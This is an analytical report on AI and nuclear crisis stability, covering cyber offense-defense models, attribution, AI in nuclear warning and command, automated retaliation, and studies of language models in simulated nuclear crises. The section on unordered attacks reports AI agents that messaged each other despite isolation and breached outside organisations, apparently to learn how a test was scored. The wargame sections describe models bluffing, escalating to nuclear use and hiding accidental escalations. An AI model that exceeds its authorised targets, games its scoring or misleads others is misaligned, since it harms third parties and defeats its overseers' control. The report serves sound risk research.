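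Some scholars find little evidence that past cyber operations led to escalation. One reason is that people react less emotionally to them than to bombs. But researchers have no comparable record of one nuclear state attacking another's command system. Separate networks and several independent ways to send orders would reduce the danger, because an intruder could disable less at once.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

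Intruders often rely on software flaws that the owner hasn't discovered. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this as a search in which both sides look for flaws at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number that the attacker can use is

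A × (N − D)/N

The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who now knows about most of the flaws an attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern for invasions. Small armies leave gaps that an attacker can break through, while large ones can cover the whole front. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern holds for missile defence.

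AI that finds software flaws easily is like extra investment by both sides, so it could make cyber attack easier for some years and then harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous. If everyone's AI tools find the same flaws, the defender benefits because it can repair whatever the attacker finds. But their model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, when in practice programmers add them all the time.

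*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders' later advantage depends on organisations investing in defence. Leading technology companies probably will, but others may lag behind. A military that takes months to test each repair could be one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that software which finds flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker.

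AI systems are already capable enough for this to matter. *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also found that cyber capability is growing faster than the earlier trend.

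None of this shows that an AI model could break into a nuclear command system, and outsiders can't test whether one could. Meanwhile, restricting access to the best models could help defenders if the people who maintain important systems get access first and use the time to fix security flaws.

### When an attack moves faster than its leaders

Nalebuff's finding that a faster crisis is no riskier assumes that leaders know how fast the danger is growing and can stop whenever they like. An AI-run operation could make both assumptions false. A president who approves a limited intrusion in the evening may find by morning that the software has spread through a dozen networks and his rival has already responded.

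It isn't clear that greater speed will favour the attacker. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that many tactics on both sides are already fast, and that attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can slow attacks down by limiting data transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

A government with missile submarines at sea can take days to investigate a cyber attack, however quickly it happened. A government is under more pressure to respond quickly if it thinks the intrusion has blinded its sensors just before a missile attack.

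### Who did it, and how many could have?

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two California teenagers and a young Israeli who had coached them.

Deterrence depends on the victim knowing whom to punish. If retaliation would do an attacker 10 units of harm, but the victim has only a 30 per cent chance of identifying him, the attacker's expected harm is 3 units. In a crisis, blaming the wrong party is worse than failing to identify the attacker. A leader who finds intruders in his warning system during a confrontation will probably blame his rival, and he may retaliate before investigators have finished. A third party could exploit this to start a fight between two others.

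AI might help investigators compare evidence faster, but it might also help attackers plant false evidence. We can still only guess which effect will be larger. A government that can safely wait for the investigation is in less danger whichever effect is larger.

More potential attackers would make the investigators' work harder and an attack more likely. If each of two states has a 1 per cent chance of launching a serious attack in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent. With twenty states or groups, it is about 18 per cent. Some of the newcomers might also have no territory to retaliate against.

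*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that as such capabilities spread, the leading developers can often use their better models to defend against weaker ones. This defense fails where attack has a built-in advantage. For example, a very capable model may not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model helped develop. The defense can also fail when a technology approaches its limits and the leaders no longer have much of a lead.

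U.S. allies can add to the danger too. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has plans to strike North Korea's with conventional ones. If it became much better at tracking those weapons, North Korea would have to fear a disarming strike from South Korea as well as from the United States. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law already allows its leaders to use nuclear weapons first if they judge that a "fatal military attack" on important targets is coming.

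### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

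At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer, which is less serious than breaching them.

The agents in the July attack and the Anthropic breaches had been told to attack something as part of security tests, but they attacked the wrong targets. This makes them more like the Soviet officers who shot down Anderson's U-2 without asking Moscow than like a machine that starts a war for reasons of its own. None of the AI incidents involved a military operation.

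The UK AI Security Institute has since produced similar behaviour under controlled conditions. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. The targets were simulated and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the figures don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they suggest that more capable models won't automatically stay within their orders.

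The July attack also shows how hard it can be for the attacker's own side to tell that it was responsible. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not find out until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a government's agents had entered a rival's warning network during a crisis, its leaders could have spent that week sincerely denying it. The rival would have had little reason to believe them, since leaders tend to assume that the other side's leaders ordered its actions.

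A government that released such agents in a crisis would make an attack that nobody ordered more likely, but it might not know how large a risk it was taking. Narrow access, reliable records of what each agent did and a tested way to shut them down would reduce the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the incidents, but a government in a crisis might be reluctant to do the same, especially if it relied on similar agents to defend its own networks.

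## What happens when AI enters nuclear warning and command?

The danger of AI in nuclear warning and command depends on where in the system a government puts it. AI could help officers reject false alarms and give a president more time to think, but it could also lead them to trust a wrong answer. If a government let software launch its missiles, it would remove the people who, during the Cold War, recognized false alarms as false.

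Americans call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes the two rules behind it: the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise.

### Reading the sensors

American radars and satellites already use partly automatic software to find and track missiles, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help these people. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of earlier launches. Software could also pick out odd readings that suggest a broken sensor, which might have caught the faulty chip behind the 1980 alarm.

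Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, is enthusiastic about such uses. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he says AI has to be used throughout the command system, as long as the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

Machine-learning software learns from examples, and nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack. Developers can use test launches and simulations, but a real attack might look different, and so might a harmless event they hadn't thought to include. Software trained on many reflections like the one that caused the Soviet alarm of 1983 would probably recognise another, but without those examples it might have raised the same false alarm.

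Sensor fusion combines data from satellites, radars and intelligence into one picture. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop AI for this purpose. If one program processes both satellite and radar data, a single error could make the two seem to agree, and the radar would no longer be an independent check. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that a combined picture may create "false confidence" (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

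### Why most alarms would still be false

When real attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a warning system examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as test launches, reflections and faults, and a real attack comes once a century. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack. Over a century it gives, on average, 100 false alarms and 0.99 correct ones. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.99/(0.99 + 100), or about 1 per cent.

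| Harmless events mistaken for an attack | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 91% |

AI that made a hundred times fewer mistakes would be a huge improvement, but half its alarms would still be false.

Adding a second sensor can also make alarms much more reliable. If a radar also makes one mistake in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of the satellite's, both will be wrong about the same event only once in a million. An alarm from both is then about 91 per cent likely to be real. But if the two sensors share software with a flaw that makes both report an attack once in 10,000 harmless events, that likelihood falls to about 9 per cent.

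The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If there is a 1 per cent chance of attack during a thirteen-day confrontation, an alarm from the original detector has about a 22 per cent chance of being real. A leader would have good reason to take it more seriously than in peacetime, but it would still probably be false.

Better software may also make people less sceptical through automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement, especially under stress. Officers using the original detector see about one false alarm a year and learn to doubt it, but if it made only one mistake in 100,000, most would never see a false alarm in their careers. If AI cuts the number of false alarms to a tenth, but officers become twenty times as likely to pass each one on to the president, he will receive twice as many as before. Nobody knows how large this effect would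 be in a real warning centre.

### From a warning to a decision

Software can identify a rocket correctly and still misjudge the threat. In 1995 Russian radar crews detected a real rocket, but Norway had given advance notice of the launch. AI that searched diplomatic messages as well as radar data might have found that notice.

A wider search could also bring in forged evidence. Dnes.bg's *How Fake Videos Could Lead to the End of the World*, a Bulgarian summary of an analysis by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a faked 2022 video of Ukraine's president telling his people to lay down their arms and a faked 2023 video of Putin announcing a general mobilisation. Dumbacher fears that such a forgery could convince a leader that a first strike was coming. It would be most dangerous during a technical false alarm, because a video alone can't put missiles on a radar screen.

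AI might also predict an attack before any missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports, based on contract records and commanders' statements, that the American military increasingly uses AI to make such predictions and to identify what it could disable to prevent a first strike. These predictions could give a president hours of warning instead of minutes. But a state that moves its launchers because it fears an attack looks much like one preparing to attack, so a wrong prediction could lead to a preemptive attack on a frightened rival.

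Once a president believes the warning, AI could help him compare his options. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that software could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths from each option more carefully than he could in a few minutes. It concedes that he might still decide better with human advisers and several hours. The danger is that the software limits the options he considers, for example by listing possible strikes but not a telephone call to the other side.

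The American military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets in the 2026 war against Iran. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning from conventional war against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The military's use of AI in the campaign does not by itself prove that AI caused this mistake, but it did leave people less time to catch mistakes.

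Peacetime planning is a safer use for AI, because people have time to check the results. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible benefits in such planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. But if software draws up new target lists during a war, people may no longer have time to check them. A hidden error in such a list could lead the rival to see a strike meant to be limited as an attack on its nuclear forces.

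AI can also watch the communications network for intruders and forged orders. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has begun adding AI to the cyber defences of nuclear command. But the two rules of nuclear command conflict here, because a program strict enough to stop every forgery may also block a genuine order, and a more lenient one may let a forgery through. Kimball adds that the Pentagon plans to link conventional and nuclear command systems, so badly configured software for conventional forces could cause the accidental use of a nuclear weapon.

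### What governments have done so far

No nuclear state is publicly known to have let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Outsiders know most about the United States. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and to update its rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

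The statements on human control in the next table come mostly from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which it last reviewed in July 2026. These statements are promises that outsiders can't verify.

| State | What is public | What is only reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Strategic Command uses AI to analyse data; the Pentagon is developing AI for missile warning; policy requires a "human in the loop" | How far live warning centres rely on AI; press reports of AI that predicts launches |
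| Russia | The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system; Moscow says human judgement remains decisive | Whether that system still operates, and whether it now includes AI |
| China | Beijing agreed with Washington in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Reports that China is adding AI to nuclear command |
| Britain and France | Both promised human control in 2022 | Any role for AI in warning or advice |
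| India and Pakistan | India promises human control; Pakistan supports the principle | Any role for AI in warning or advice |
| Israel and North Korea | The survey lists no statement from either | Any use of AI in nuclear forces |

Specialists disagree about how fast AI is entering nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to nuclear command. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI rapidly, but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to give up control of those decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

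Scharre and Depp take a middle position. In 2024 they argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities and risks, and urged nuclear states to commit to human control. Looking back in June 2026, they found that at the Pentagon, nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to military planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They called China's 2024 statement "a valuable first step" but thought much work remained.

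Their account fits the public evidence best, though it is only partly reassuring. A president in a nuclear crisis would rely on the same intelligence agencies and planners as in a conventional war, so AI could influence his decision without being part of the nuclear command system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes a similar point. It is unclear how much control people have if they depend on AI to tell them what is happening, or if events move too fast to follow without it.

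### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed its leaders. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

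Perimeter was only partly automatic. A person had to switch it on, and the official in the bunker still had to decide whether to launch. The system also responded to an explosion, whereas an early-warning system responds to signs of incoming missiles. The sunlight that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 could not have triggered Perimeter, since it could not have shaken the ground or produced radiation. But the official would have been a weak safeguard, because he would have had good reason to think that his country had been attacked and his superiors were dead, and he would have had nobody to ask.

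A system like this could make leaders more patient. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the system can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War.

### Does the United States need a Dead Hand?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own automated system for nuclear retaliation (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. An enemy might then hope to escape retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications, and an automated system would remove that hope. The argument is serious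 because missile submarines do little to deter an attack if nobody can order them to fire.

But a government has other ways to get an order to a submarine. It can build more communications links and arrange in advance who takes command if the president dies. The case for automation is stronger for a state with a small arsenal and an easily destroyed command centre, but such a state probably also has fewer sensors for checking an alarm.

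Schwartz and Horowitz collect other objections. Automated systems can fail, as the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX did in the fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019. A hacker could fake an attack to start a war between two enemies, or disable the system just before a real attack. If the system used machine learning, its designers might not be able to explain its decisions and would have almost no data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

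### Can a machine make a threat more believable?

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for defence, while Schwartz and Horowitz worry that an aggressor could use it for coercion. Automating the launch could make a suicidal threat more credible, because fear of retaliation may stop a leader from carrying it out but will not stop a computer. A driver in a game of chicken makes a similar commitment by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

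Survey experiments in Britain tested this idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. He keeps control of the weapons in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants read in both versions that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the second that the automated system is on.

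| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
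| Effect on the perceived chance of a launch by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first study, automation raised the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Support for defying him was still between 42 and 47 per cent. The study stated outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, but the researchers removed this wording from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the effect.

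The results from the members of Parliament (MPs) are harder to explain. According to the theory, automation makes people back down because they think a launch is more likely. The MPs put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent in both versions but were still less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

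In an earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the MPs also assessed an ambiguous threat and put the chance of nuclear use at about 34 per cent. So an explicit threat did more to convince them than automation did.

The experiments provide some evidence that automation could help an aggressor, but not enough to estimate how much. All the participants were British, their choices had no consequences, and the sample of MPs was small. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might be unable to confirm that the system was on, or to rule out that Putin had a secret way to stop it, which he would have good reason to want.

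### Why the more believable threat is also more dangerous

A leader's freedom to change his mind makes his threat doubtful, but it also lets him ignore a false alarm. Automation removes that freedom, which makes the threat more credible and a false alarm more dangerous.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Russian sensors have a 0.1 per cent chance each day of mistaking something harmless for a NATO attack. Over a thirty-day crisis, an automated system would have about a 3 per cent chance of launching even if NATO did everything Putin demanded. If a person had to approve any launch and rejected nine out of ten false alarms, the risk would be about 0.3 per cent.

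Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of such an accident might persuade NATO to back down. This is what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", so Russia would share the risk. A leader who would accept at most a 1 per cent risk of war should therefore never switch this system on, but might do so if he believed its makers' claims that it was safer.

The danger also gives NATO less reason to comply. If NATO stays out of Estonia but the Russian launch system remains on, NATO's cities are still at risk. Some NATO leaders might then argue for disabling the system, and Russian sensors could wrongly register the attempt as the attack they were built to detect.

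Two automated systems facing each other would be worse, because a mistaken launch by one could trigger a launch by the other before anyone could intervene. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but no country could fully undo the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

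## How do AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

AI models often threaten to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but how readily they use them depends heavily on the simulation's rules. In one study from August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear launch in every English-language run, while in another from the same month it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers.

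GPT-5.2 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can reason, advise and act by writing. Two studies from 2024 were among the first to test such models in military crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early on, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices.

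Researchers have since tested more capable models in longer games, where each side predicts the other's moves and can mislead it. They have also started asking models the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. Few studies have compared the models with human players.

### Payne's 21 games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. One state had more warheads and the other a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

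On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced a move and separately chose its real one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

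Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

Any nuclear move, even a threat, also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that escalated it by one to three steps. Only the side that made the move knew the escalation was accidental.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
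|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Here, signalling means at least announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and strategic war means attacking the rival's capital and population centres. Each percentage is out of 14, because a game between two copies of a model counts twice. The bottom row represents three cases. Gemini chose strategic war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice escalated its lesser nuclear moves to strategic war.

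No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any of them made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which they did in about 7 per cent of moves.

### What does the 95 per cent figure count?

Many news reports gave a figure of 95 per cent but differed on what it measured. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* used it for both nuclear strikes and nuclear signalling. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported that about 75 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear weapons.

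Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above, also in 95 per cent. Each figure fits 20 games out of 21. The exception for tactical use was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond signalling. Live Science's figure is close to 76 per cent, the average of the three models' own rates. That average is the share of players that reached tactical use or above, whereas Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games in which at least one player did.

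Even so, 95 per cent probably overstates how many games involved a nuclear explosion in combat. Payne's category of "tactical use" also includes every higher step on the ladder, and two of those steps are only threats to destroy cities. He says states made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three different games, and nobody went on to use a nuclear weapon in any of them, the figure would be 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent. That is still very high, though it would include any use that began as an accident.

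The models chose nuclear weapons in at most about 11 per cent of their moves, so none of these figures means that a model did so 95 per cent of the time it had the chance. Payne counted 28 moves at the level of tactical nuclear use or above before a game's last turn. If both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 moves.

### What deadlines did

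GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. The average level of aggression barely changed for either Claude or Gemini.

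In one game, the prompt told each side that its rival was trying to overthrow its government. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, often threatening stronger action than it took. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation, but on the 19th turn GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an all-out attack.

The sample is small, but this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's nine nuclear cases included all eight of its appearances with a deadline. If those nine cases had fallen at random among its 14 appearances, this would have happened only about 0.3 per cent of the time. It is much less certain that the deadline itself caused the difference. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about an imminent nuclear attack, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the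 effects of deadline and story. According to the prompt for that story, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action".

The scoring could also explain much of the effect. Under the earlier formula, a player should accept a risk of war of up to v/(v + D), where D is how much worse war would be than yielding. A model that is behind on the last turn will lose anyway, so if the scoring treats nuclear war as no worse than losing, D is 0 and any risk is worth taking. In Payne's game, a side that launched an all-out attack alone could win, and the result counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. For a real president about to lose a disputed province, D would still be above 0, because war could also destroy his own cities.

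But the scoring can't explain everything, since two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns under the same rules without using a nuclear weapon. Claude was also somewhat cautious in one of the games about an imminent attack. It noted that its intelligence was uncertain, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won.

### Did nuclear threats work?

Payne's figures are good evidence that threats seldom made a rival back down. He counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. But the figures don't show that threats usually provoked counter-escalation, because the other 73 per cent includes rivals that stayed at the same level as well as those that escalated. Also, GPT-5.2 made 241 of the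 threats, and it often failed to carry them out.

Using a nuclear weapon was no more effective. In Payne's appendix, the rival de-escalated after 4 of the 28 moves (14 per cent) at the level of tactical nuclear use or above. His main text gives 18 per cent, which would be 5 of the 28. To judge whether threats or attacks had any effect, we would also need to know how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened or attacked.

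These results fit Schelling's point that compellence is hard, but the game made it harder. A side lost territory if it backed down while its rival kept pressing, and neither side could sign an agreement that would stop the other from demanding more, as Kennedy and Khrushchev could when they traded missile withdrawals and promises in 1962.

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. In the game between two copies of Claude, each side generally expected the other to do what it said. Nuclear escalation began on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. This may be because credible threats deter a leader only if he believes his rival will hold back when he does. If he is sure the rival will attack regardless, he has a reason to attack first.

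The evidence for this finding is weak because it comes from only the three games in which models played copies of themselves. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played the most peaceful of the three games. The two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, and its rivals took advantage of that reputation. What a side is trusted to do therefore seems to matter more than how much it is trusted.

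Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Models were prompted to consider telling the rival when an escalation was unintended, but none did. The rivals assumed the accidents were deliberate, the bias Jervis described in human leaders. That assumption was reasonable in this game, since most escalations were deliberate and the rival could not tell which were accidents.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accident rule. One of its objections is that accidents could only raise the level of violence, even though real malfunctions can also stop a weapon from firing.

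### The same model in different tests

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In 76 scenarios, the model advised a nuclear state in a crisis and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The rest concerned arms control, another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers made 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding some sentences, and gave each prompt to every model five times.

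Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and 23 per cent from GLM-4.7, another Chinese model. The models almost always advised states without nuclear weapons not to build them.

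In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in what the prompt called an academic game. Each model advised the only state with nuclear weapons and had already armed them. Launching would win the game at once, and retaliation was impossible. The prompt said that the leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians or ethics.

Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition. But Claude Opus 4.6, answering in English, launched in 90 per cent of runs in which it would otherwise lose and never when it was level or ahead.

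GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | Decision | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Repeated moves against a nuclear rival | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Repeated moves against a nuclear rival | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, in English | One move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 90 of 90 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation per prompt | Under 2% of answers |

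Payne's numbers again include the threats to destroy cities. They also cover whole games, which lasted 16 turns on average and so gave each model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. Repetition therefore explains some of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues, but far too little to account for eight out of eight.

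The larger difference between the studies is probably in the models' incentives. Payne and Touchent both rewarded winning and imposed little penalty on the side that started a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues asked the models for advice and named no winner. Their result is more relevant to a government adviser, although a single multiple-choice answer can't show how advice would change as a crisis got worse.

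Other games have also ended with some restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a long border dispute. After reading Rivera and Payne, they expected escalation, but the two states avoided war. Both sides' restraint had limits, though, because the game still included nuclear demonstrations.

### Small changes and unstable answers

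An instruction that seems harmless can change a model's decision. When the rival was nearly beaten, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs. The rate rose to 93 per cent when he added an instruction to write all its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when he kept the English prompt and told it to reason in Japanese.

The model's Japanese answers often mentioned the moral consequences of an attack. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but he couldn't inspect the training data to test this. Most of the other models launched at high rates in every language, so translating the question isn't a reliable safeguard.

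Models can also change their answers when the situation has not changed. Jensen and colleagues ran each of their escalation prompts five times, shuffling the order of the options between runs, and got the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

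A model can be consistent without being safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, at 1.9 per cent.

The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap could reflect a bias or real differences in military strategy, and Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell which from their design.

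### What can governments learn from these games?

Payne told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said that AI already advises human strategists. His best argument for simulations is that they can run many crises with few resources and reveal unexpected behaviour before a government relies on a model. For example, GPT-5.2 looked passive in his games without a deadline, so a government that had tested it only in those games would have misjudged it.

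The games are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. Fourteen games per model are too few to rule out rare disasters. None of Claude's 14 games ended in strategic nuclear war, but the true rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, calculated by the same method as the upper limit on the annual risk of nuclear war. The models also go out of date quickly. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues all tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, and we cannot assume that a newer model will behave like an older one.

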